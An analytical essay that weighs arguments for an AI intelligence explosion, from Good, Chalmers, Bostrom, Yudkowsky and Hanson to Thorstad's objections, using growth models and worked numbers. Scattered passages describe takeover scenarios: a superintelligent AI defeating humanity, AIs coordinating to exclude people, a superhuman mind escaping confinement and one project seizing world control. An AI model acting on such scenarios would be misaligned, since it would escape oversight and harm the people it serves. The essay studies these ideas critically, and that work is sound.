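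A company's lead over its closest rival matters more for locality than the lag between open and closed models. In Epoch AI's data for spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. The uncertainty in each score is larger than the differences between them, so no company had a clear lead, at least among released models.

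### Is four months a long time?

If progress is slow, a rival four months behind has almost the same technology. If progress speeds up while the lag stays at four months, the gap in capability widens. When capability doubles every *d* months, the leader is 2<sup>4/*d*</sup> times as capable as the rival.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a four-month lag | Lag at which the leader is twice as capable |
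|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 12 months |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 months |
| 1 month | 16 times | 1 month |

If capability means the length of task an AI can complete, the last row compares an AI that can do a day's work with one that can do sixteen days' work. The middle row roughly matches hacking ability. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimates the length of hacking task AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trail by about 5.7 months, which is about one doubling.

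In Yudkowsky's most extreme example, rival states already have uploads running ten thousand times as fast as people. One state discovers, fifty minutes before the others, how to make its uploads think 50% faster. Those fifty minutes are about a year for the uploads, and the extra speed gives them another half year of work, in which they may find further improvements. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to happen, and he acknowledged that being first would bring no special advantage if the first uploads ran at a hundredth of human speed.

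The lag might shrink, because followers can use AI in their own research to copy the leader faster. Suppose followers spend three months of the four-month lag on research that AI can speed up fourfold, and one month on a training run that it can't speed up. The lag then falls to 1.75 months. If capability doubles every month, the leader is about 3.4 times as capable as the followers, instead of 16 times. Whether gains stay inside one project therefore depends on whether copying speeds up as much as discovery does.

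Whether gains stay inside one project also depends on how long the explosion lasts. If it took three years, a follower four months behind would stay close to the leader for almost all of that time. If it took six weeks, the leader would finish before the follower had begun. Present lags therefore fit Hanson's picture as long as progress takes months or years, but they wouldn't prevent the kind of local explosion Yudkowsky described.

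Computing power could preserve a lead even after everyone has the same software. A rival with a tenth as many chips can run only a tenth as many automated researchers. So far, followers have come close to leaders' earlier results with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the open model Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computing power to train as GPT-5, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Nearly six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. But reaching last year's level with few chips is easier than keeping up with a leader who is using many more. However, a leader that buys its chips from outside suppliers can't speed up its hardware progress alone, and its rivals can buy from the same suppliers.

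Secrecy lengthens the lag, because rivals can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use. But a company that keeps its best model to itself, as Hanson's UberTool planned to do with its tools, gives up sales that could have paid for more chips. It might accept that loss if the model were worth more for doing research than it would earn in sales.

Unreleased models also make the lag hard to measure from outside. Suppose the best open model is four months behind the best released model, which is six months behind a model that its maker uses only internally. The real lag is then ten months. If capability doubles every four months, the internal model is about 5.7 times as capable as the open one, but public tests would show only a twofold difference.

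## Capabilities that a less able mind cannot foresee

Most estimates of how fast AI might improve itself assume methods that people already know. An AI better at research than people might find new ones. This argument, which Yudkowsky called "magic", was the last on his original list of reasons to expect sudden progress.

The argument, as Yudkowsky set it out in *Recursion, Magic*, has four steps:

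1. People have been bad at foreseeing what later people would achieve. Victorians would have predicted flying machines or gigantic engines, and a few visionaries might have suggested space travel or mechanical computers, but hardly anyone would have thought of nanotechnology.
2. Everyone in that comparison was human. A smarter mind would differ from us by more than we differ from the Victorians. Yudkowsky's examples were what a gun is to a wolf, and what genetic engineering is to natural selection.
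3. Greater ability helps with almost any goal, so such a mind would try to improve itself.
4. It would search more creatively than we can, so it might find larger jumps than any we can picture.

Yudkowsky concluded that people should expect a significant chance of being as surprised as the Victorians would have been by nanotechnology, rather than just surprised that nanotechnology arrived 50% faster than they thought.

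The argument assumes that somebody has already built a mind smarter than people. It therefore gives a reason to distrust estimates of what would happen after a self-improving AI got past human ability, but no reason to think that one would. One reader objected that the argument can't work without evidence that insight helps with building minds.

### Vinge's wall

The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge met a similar limit in his own work. He once tried to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence, but the editor John Campbell rejected it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the opening of Campbell's letter, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

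Vinge later applied this idea to history. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" and said that people would have to discard their models once greater-than-human intelligence arrived. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview in Wired, he called things beyond that point "completely unknowable".

Taken literally, this would rule out a forecast of explosive progress as firmly as a forecast of stagnation. Vinge made forecasts anyway. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, expected much faster progress afterwards, and argued that people couldn't keep a superhuman mind confined. Arbital's position is more moderate and easier to defend: people can know some things about a smarter mind without being able to predict exactly what it will do.

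### Knowing who will win

Yudkowsky explained this position in *Expected Creative Surprises*, an October 2008 post. He played chess about twice a year, and he imagined a game against the former world champion Garry Kasparov. If he could always predict Kasparov's moves, he could make the same moves and play equally well. He can't predict them, but he can be nearly certain that Kasparov will win.

Yudkowsky then imagined a second opponent, a computer that picks its moves at random. In each position, it chooses each legal move with the probability Yudkowsky gives to Kasparov making that move. On every turn, he has exactly the same expectations about the computer's next move as he would have about Kasparov's, yet he would easily beat the computer.

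Suppose Yudkowsky is playing chess against Kasparov and gives him a 2% chance of sacrificing his queen on any move, and this is right on average. Kasparov makes the sacrifice in positions where it works, so it is bad news for Yudkowsky. A computer that picks moves at random with the same probabilities usually sacrifices its queen for nothing, which is good news for him. Over 40 moves, there is a 55% chance that the computer throws away its queen.

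A forecast about a smarter mind can be reasonable even if nobody can describe the steps that mind would take, but it still needs support. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he expects to arrive because he knows that his friend wants to get him there, can plan a route and knows the city.

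A reader replied that there was nothing strange about this. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. People expect Kasparov to win because he has beaten so many other strong players.

No self-improving AI has a record like that. EURISKO, one of the closest cases, ran out of improvements. Even a very able player also can't win if the game doesn't allow it. Yudkowsky (2015) pointed out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. He added that this holds only while the player can't act outside the game, for example by paying a bystander to punch its opponent. If further improvements to AI are scarce or very hard to find, a brilliant AI could be in much the same position. The chess example doesn't help to settle whether they are,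 which is again the question about returns.

### Wolves and Victorians

The second step of the argument depends on how large the gap would be, and Vinge thought it would be profound. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight even after a thousand years of experience.

In 2015, Yudkowsky gave a less extreme example. Someone in the 11th century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not recognize it as a way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know the physics. But they could learn the physics, or switch the machine on and feel the cold air, whereas a wolf can't learn how a gun works however many times it sees one fired.

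Game-playing programs have so far been more like the air conditioner. According to an essay on the Future of Life Institute's website, professional Go players thought AlphaGo was making mistakes, partly because they expected a strong player to hold more visible territory early on. Everyone knew AlphaGo was built to win, so the surprise was in its method. AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess, was easier to follow. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* reports that experts could understand most of its moves, sometimes after playing out a few variations. AlphaZero also lost 24 of its 1,200 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program.

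Chess has simple rules that everyone knows, so this is weak evidence about an AI that does science. It does show that people can fail to foresee a move and still understand it afterwards.

### Physical limits and failed forecasts

Yudkowsky noted that later civilizations have done things that earlier ones believed violated the laws of physics. He thought that if prophets in 1900 had listed what humanity could never do, people would have done some of those things, such as turning lead into gold, before the century ended.

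A reader thought that those prophets would still have gotten some limits right, and quoted the physicist Arthur Eddington. Eddington would consider a theory that conflicted with the accepted equations of electromagnetism, or even with an experiment, but he saw no hope for one that conflicted with the second law of thermodynamics, which limits how much work an engine can get from heat.

For example, an engineer in 1900 could calculate that no engine running between a boiler at 600 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin would ever turn more than

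1 − 300/600 = 50%

of the heat into work. That is still true. But the calculation would not have helped the engineer to foresee nuclear power, and a limit on AI could be just as uninformative. Davidson and Houlden, for instance, guessed that software could become at least a million times as efficient before reaching its limit.

The record of failed forecasts is more damaging to the first step. Yudkowsky counted feats that nobody expected, but people have also expected many feats that came late or never. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear in the twentieth century. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet AI researchers $1,000 that no computer would beat him by 1978. *Chess and Informatics* recounts that he won the bet by 4.5 to 1.5, and a computer didn't defeat Kasparov in a match until 1997. The researchers were right that computers would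 beat strong players, but they expected it too soon.

Another reader complained that crackpots everywhere appeal to past surprises. The inventor of a perpetual-motion machine can point out that the Victorians were wrong too. Past surprises are a good reason to be less certain of any detailed forecast, including one of very fast self-improvement, but they can't show which of the things that now seem impossible will happen.

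### Would the surprise be faster progress?

Less certainty could mean slower progress than expected as well as faster. Yudkowsky's third and fourth steps are supposed to explain why faster is more likely. Unlike the weather, an AI that wanted to improve itself would look for shortcuts.

Researchers may overestimate how long a smarter mind would take to improve an AI, because it could find a faster method than any they know. Suppose they can think of three ways to make an AI ten times as capable, which would take 8, 12 and 20 months. A smarter mind that knew all three and could think of others should need at most 8 months. If it found a way that took 2, the researchers' estimate of 8 months would be four times the time needed.

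However, this assumes that the researchers' estimates are right for the methods they know. If each method also needs six months of testing that nobody foresaw, the researchers' best method would take 14 months and the AI's would take 8. Even with its excellent shortcut, the AI would finish exactly when the researchers had originally expected.

The chess example doesn't help here either. An amateur can know that Kasparov will win without knowing whether Kasparov will need 25 moves or 60. An unforeseeable invention can also take a long time to arrive, as the air conditioner did after the 11th century.

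Two recent AI developments surprised people in opposite directions, but neither was a feat that nobody could have imagined. In METR's first trial with early-2025 models, experienced developers expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down. The large jumps in AI's hacking ability in 2026 stood out for their timing, since people had long expected AI to become good at hacking.

Yudkowsky later acknowledged that during the 2010s deep learning, the training of large neural networks, scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than in the picture he had argued for against Hanson. This supports his warning that progress can be faster than people expect. But human researchers did the work, so it isn't evidence of a smarter mind finding shortcuts.

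### How people think about distant things

On 26 November 2008, the day after Yudkowsky's post, Hanson published one about a bias in how people think about the future. He drew on a psychology article by Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, which found that people think more abstractly about things that are unlikely or that are distant in time, space or social terms. For example, students were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory when they expected the experiment to take place further in the future.

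Hanson inferred that people rely too much on trends, theories and loose abstractions when they consider distant futures, and too little on details. He thought they tend to see history as leading inevitably to a global conflict with a united and alien enemy, and neglect the possibility of trillions of quirky creatures, not so different from us, who mostly get along. He granted that this bias doesn't show that the view is wrong.

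Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was merely reversing the bias. If people are too ready to believe in a future with nine particular features, it doesn't follow that the future will have none of them. If each feature independently has an even chance of occurring, a future with all nine has a probability of 1 in 512, and so does a future with none. Yudkowsky said the bias should make people consider more carefully the futures that lack at least one of the features. Hanson answered that people seem to keep adding features that fit a scenario, however many it already has.

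Yudkowsky was right about the logic, and Hanson's own forecast is open to the same suspicion, since he predicted the next growth mode from a trend with three jumps. But the argument from unforeseeable capability is extremely abstract. In a 2012 post collected in *Our Thinking*, Hanson guessed that the most accurate futurists use hundreds of clues, many of them weak, while those who get the most attention repeat a single clear idea. He told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that even AI researchers' forecasts change with the wording of the question.

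### The version in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in "We'd Lose", the sixth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They used it to address whether a superintelligent AI could defeat humanity, rather than how quickly an AI could become superintelligent.

*Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, by Quirk, summarizes the chapter, in which Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to the Aztecs facing guns and imagine teaching an ancient blacksmith to build a refrigerator. They admit that they don't know which method an AI would use, calling this "a hard call", and then suggest several technologies, all of which Quirk found fantastical in some way. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, the book's online supplement repeats the chess argument with a newer program, Stockfish 17. People can't predict its moves,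 but they can easily predict that it will beat them. Likewise, the supplement argues, a smarter AI's actions are harder to predict, but it is more likely to achieve its goals.

Some reviewers wanted more detail. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complained of examples that don't quite make sense and premises that the book doesn't fully explain, and *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called the book's argument vague and completely abstract. The chess example is a fair reply to anyone who demands the exact method, but it doesn't answer someone who doubts the premises, because a person who predicts Stockfish's win already knows the rules, Stockfish's goal and its strength.

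King (2023), in *The way AGI wins could look very stupid*, draws a different lesson from chess. Chess computers play any move that works, even if it looks ugly or absurd to people. An AI's winning strategy might likewise look stupid rather than involve wondrous new technology. If so, an AI might surprise people without being far beyond human science.

A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* argued that chess is misleading because the real world is much less predictable. The commenter said that even a much smarter meteorologist would struggle to forecast the weather a year ahead better than the commenter could, so intelligence might matter on average over a long time but not in a single contest. In a similar discussion at Understanding AI, one reader thought an AI could wipe out humanity even if its predictions were far from perfect.

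The second reader has a point, since Yudkowsky's friend can reach the airport by reacting to traffic on the way, without predicting it. But reacting means waiting to see what happens. An AI that has to run experiments and correct its mistakes can still succeed, but only as fast as the results come in.

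## Which mechanism each explosion argument needs

Unforeseeable capabilities can speed up an explosion only once somebody has built a mind smarter than people. Other mechanisms have to lead to that point, and the main arguments rely on different ones. One can identify which mechanisms an argument needs by writing it as numbered premises, removing one mechanism and checking how much of the conclusion still follows.

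Good's argument is the simplest case because its only mechanism is recursion. Without the assumption that a better machine is also a better designer, there would be one very clever machine but no intelligence explosion.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's paragraph so that critics would have to name the step they reject. He defined "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" as one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

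1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Each step holds only "absent defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was disinclination or active prevention.

The step from AI to AI+ needs only a method that people can extend, not recursion. Machine learning is probably such a method, but copying a human brain may not be, because a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original.

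The step to AI++ is the first to use recursion. It rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the recursion continues, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level.

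Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), recounts a parody that makes the same point. A teacher in one of his audiences imagined a "superteacher", who is better than anyone at teaching, including teaching teachers. The superteacher would train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This loop is as complete as Good's, but there is little reason to think a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who teach 10% better.

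Even if the proportionality thesis is true, it doesn't make progress accelerate. If every generation takes two years, 49 generations take 98 years. Chalmers treated speed separately. If each generation also thinks twice as fast as the one before, all 49 take less than four years.

He supported the thesis with the example of Alan Turing, arguing that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one data point from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the pattern would last through many generations. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers.

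Chalmers has a version of the argument that avoids this second problem by replacing intelligence with any ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of that ability. But the Turing example doesn't support that version either, because, as Thorstad notes, it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

If the proportionality thesis is false, faster thinking and greater numbers of thinkers might still achieve a lot. Chalmers imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. It would have to think roughly 160 million times as fast as they did, so this fallback would require very powerful hardware.

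### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the returns on effort an explicit part of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. The argument then runs as follows:

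1. Intelligence changes at the rate this ratio gives.
2. At some point the system does most of the work of improving itself, so optimization power rises with its intelligence.
3. Recalcitrance stays low or falls.
4. Therefore, intelligence explodes.
5. If the explosion is fast enough, one project gets far enough ahead to take control of the world.

In Bostrom's worked example, human effort alone doubles the system's intelligence, *I*, every 18 months, and recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. Thorstad quotes the result that once the system adds its own effort, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by about 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

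These figures follow if people's effort stays constant and the system at first contributes as much as they do. Setting *I* to 1 at that moment gives

d*I*/d*t* = *c*(1 + *I*) × *I*, where *c* = ln 2 / 18 per month.

The bracket is the combined effort, and dividing it by a recalcitrance of 1/*I* means multiplying by *I*. The solution is

*I* / (1 + *I*) = ½ × 2<sup>*t*/18</sup>.

The right-hand side reaches one after 18 months, which is possible only if *I* is infinite. The table shows how the result changes with recalcitrance when the starting pace and the recursion stay the same.

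| As intelligence grows, recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/*I* | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| rises in proportion to *I* | 15 months | about 2,100 years |

In the research equation that economists use for software, the first row corresponds to a *β* of zero, which means a team of constant size can keep doubling the system at the same pace forever. Chan and colleagues' average for *β* was about 1, which corresponds to the middle row. At that value, software could explode only if doubling the number of researchers more than doubled the pace of progress.

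Bostrom based the 1/*I* assumption on Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad answers that Moore's law took increasing effort to sustain, since the research needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

On Bostrom's definition, that doesn't follow for hardware. Chips that double in power every two years become about three million times as powerful in 43 years. A doubling at the end of that period added about three million times as much computing power as one at the start, for 18 times the effort, so the effort per unit of computing power fell about 165,000-fold. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his further claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power.

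Bostrom also gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance, which roughly match mechanisms on Yudkowsky's list. Quick improvements to the first emulated brain would be a cascade. Unread libraries and spare computers are overhangs, and a single clever piece of software would be an insight. He also thought that general reasoning might eventually become good enough to improve itself, which is recursion. Thorstad finds the cascade and the overhangs plausible but sees no reason to think they would be enough for an explosion. He thinks the insight and recursion arguments merely restate the hope of one.

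A better argument against the overhangs appears in a comment on *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of the chapter. It is that the overhangs are one-off events, which developers will probably have used up before an AI reaches human level. Another comment was that an AI able to read extremely fast would presumably have read most of the internet while it was still stupid. This happened with language models, which companies trained on enormous amounts of text long before the models could do research. Without the overhangs, Bostrom's case rests on the growth of optimization power, and therefore on recursion.

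### Yudkowsky's fast and local rise

Yudkowsky listed his own positions on 11 December 2008, in one of the last posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged. Together with his earlier posts on locality, they give this argument:

1. An AI becomes able to improve itself in a sustained and strong way, probably well before it can write its own textbook on AI theory.
2. Improvements don't run short until it is well past human level.
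3. Computers work so quickly that the whole process is fast by human standards.
4. The improvements, and the further ones they lead to, stay inside the project.
5. Therefore, one project gets far ahead of everyone else.

If improvements spread, the whole AI sector could explode together, much as Hanson imagined. Yudkowsky feared that outcome too, because he thought the AIs could easily coordinate to exclude people from their legal systems. So his argument for danger can hold without locality, although his argument for one dominant project needs it.

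He also said that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years rather than a week. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but has been done before. A slower rise therefore makes locality harder to maintain, even if recursion works as he expected.

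### Automated research on software

The recent argument, which Chan and colleagues and the researchers at Forethought examined, starts with a research system rather than a single mind that rewrites itself. A 2019 report from the Future of Humanity Institute had already suggested a "technology-centered model of recursive improvement" based on automated research and development. The newer argument has four steps:

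1. AI comes to do all the research on AI software.
2. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, or better ones.
3. The returns parameter, *r*, is above one, even after allowing for the chips that experiments need.
4. Therefore, software progress speeds up without any new chips, until *r* falls below one.

This argument depends very little on the rest of Yudkowsky's list. A thousand small improvements can raise *r* as much as one large insight, and the automated researchers don't have to be cleverer than people if there are enough of them. If *r* is below one from the start, the result is only a temporary burst of progress.

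### Removing one mechanism at a time

Recursion can accelerate progress without any new insight if returns are high enough, as in the software argument. An insight without recursion gives a jump, after which the laboratory returns to its old pace unless the insight also made research easier. A cascade without a cycle ends when its advances stop leading to new ones. None of these makes one project dominant if its rivals quickly get the same improvements.

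In the table, a mechanism is "needed" if the conclusion fails without it, "helpful" if it makes the conclusion more likely or the rise faster, and "idle" if removing it changes nothing. Recursion is a kind of cycle, so an argument that needs recursion also needs a cycle.

| Argument | Cascade | Recursion | Insight | Unforeseeable capability | Overhang | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | idle | needed | idle | idle | idle | idle |
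| Chalmers | idle | needed | helpful | idle | idle | idle |
| Bostrom: an explosion | helpful | needed | helpful | idle | helpful | idle |
| Bostrom: control by one project | helpful | needed | helpful | idle | helpful | needed |
| Yudkowsky's FOOM | helpful | needed | helpful | helpful | helpful | needed |
| Automated software research | idle | needed | helpful | idle | helpful | idle |

Some of these marks are debatable. Yudkowsky might have said that insight is needed, since he blamed EURISKO's failure on a lack of it. But a loop without insight could still take off if it had enough computing power to make up for a clumsy search.

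Every argument also needs returns that hold up as the system improves, a condition that is not among Yudkowsky's seven mechanisms. The teaching explosion has recursion but fails because it lacks those returns.

### Is Yudkowsky's case disjunctive?

Yudkowsky didn't think that his case depended on a single chain of premises. On 9 December 2008 he reduced it to three slogans that would fit on a T-shirt:

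- Computing power doubles every eighteen months, so what happens when computers do the research?
- Human brains are built very much like chimpanzee brains but achieve far more, so the upward slope must be steep.
- Human brains are only four times as big as chimpanzee brains, so what happens when an AI suddenly gets a thousand times as much hardware?

He called these "to some extent disjunctive", because any one of them might cause a sudden takeoff by itself. He also quoted the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who observed that lawyers avoid arguing that one of several stories must be true, even though this is more probable than a single story in which every part must be true.

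The removal test suggests that the slogans are less independent than they look. The first provides recursion, but recursion won't produce an explosion without good returns. The slogan about chimpanzees is a claim about returns, and without recursion, human researchers would have to make further improvements at their own pace. Extra hardware could cause a jump by itself, but only if the returns to hardware are high.

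Adding routes raises the chance that at least one works by much less when they all share a doubtful premise. If each of the three routes has a 20% chance of working and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Now suppose that all three require good returns, which have a 25% chance, and that each route then works four times out of five. Each still has a 20% chance, but the chance that at least one works is only about 25%. If there is then an even chance that the gains stay inside one project, the probability of FOOM is about 12%.

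Hanson replied the next day in a post called "What Core Argument?". He objected to how much growth Yudkowsky seemed to expect, which he put at more than twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings, in about a week. That is one doubling every 2.8 hours. He reasoned that an AI able to take over the world must be able to do roughly as much as ten billion people, and that it would start out far less capable than one person.

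Hanson said that few AI researchers or growth economists would expect such growth and that the usual historical comparisons didn't suggest it either. He also repeated that a FOOM would need a loop "much stronger than contrary muting effects".

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had misread his numbers. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had nanotechnology, and more after that. Two to six orders of magnitude is about 7 to 20 doublings, which is much easier to believe than sixty. But rivals can catch up during those years of preparation, so the more modest claim about growth makes locality harder to defend.

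They also disagreed about the returns beyond human level. Yudkowsky thought that human scientists waste so much effort on red herrings and silly ideas that removing such flaws would speed up the thinking in research at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he might be able to tell that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. He was right that seeing a flaw is different from knowing how to fix it. The flaws in human thinking suggest that better minds are possible, but they don't show how hard it is to build one.

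### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt a strong version of the hypothesis, in which the general intelligence of self-improving systems grows at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. The defenders' answers below come from earlier work, or from software research that wasn't written in response to him.

**Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.** This principle sets the burden of proof for all the arguments and doesn't attack any particular premise. As a warning, Thorstad gives the example of world population, which grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century. A 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

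Yudkowsky had argued that a rise of less than a week shouldn't sound extraordinary. A 2-gigahertz processor performs about 10<sup>15</sup> steps in a week and 10<sup>19</sup> in a century. He considered this a narrow range, and concluded that any FOOM would probably take less than a week or more than a century. He admitted that this was a naive version of the argument, and it depends heavily on which durations count as possible. If every tenfold range of durations is equally likely, from the shortest time in physics to the age of the universe, the chance of landing between a week and a century is about 6%. If the possible durations run only from an hour to a thousand years, the chance is over 50%.

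**Good ideas become harder to find.** This objection applies to the proportionality thesis, to Bostrom's premise of low recalcitrance and to the premise that *r* is above one. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first no matter who is fishing. A billion dollars of research produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He argues that even a small decline in returns becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

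The number of researchers can compound too. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency makes the next 1.5 times as hard. After ten doublings, the next one takes about 58 times as much work, but the same chips can run 1,024 times as many automated researchers. The objection succeeds only if difficulty grows faster than research effort, and estimates of *r* are meant to measure whether it does.

The bottleneck objection is that if nine tenths of a process can be sped up but the remaining tenth can't, the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. It challenges the premise that AI will do all the research, and it also applies to experiments that need more chips. Thorstad says in his summary that a single bottleneck could halt an explosion. But in his example, the process first becomes almost ten times as fast, which would be a very large change in AI research.

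Physical and financial constraints limit how long an explosion can last. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers accepted that physical laws impose limits but thought it would be surprising if evolution had come close to them. The objection is strongest against claims of endless growth and much weaker against claims of software gains on existing chips.

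Thorstad's best objection to Bostrom's use of Moore's law is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

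Whether an explosion argument succeeds also depends on the unit of measurement. Chalmers noted that his argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of that scale. Thorstad invited defenders to supply a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and METR's task-length measure now does. But computing power and research effort also grew exponentially, so this trend doesn't show that an AI's own contribution would make growth accelerate.

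Thorstad makes a good case that nobody has justified expecting explosive growth over many orders of magnitude. He does not rule out a shorter burst, and he grants that research in its early stages often has constant or increasing returns.

### Critics who accept acceleration

Other critics accept that AI can speed up its own development. Christiano disputes that an intelligence explosion would be sudden, and Hanson disputes that it would be local, while Naam doubts that the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

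Hanson told Chalmers that the conclusion about AI++ was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would reach that level anyway. Chalmers replied that at three points a decade, IQ scores would rise by only 90 points in 300 years. That might produce AI+ levels of intelligence, but it would fall far short of the gap between a human and a mouse.
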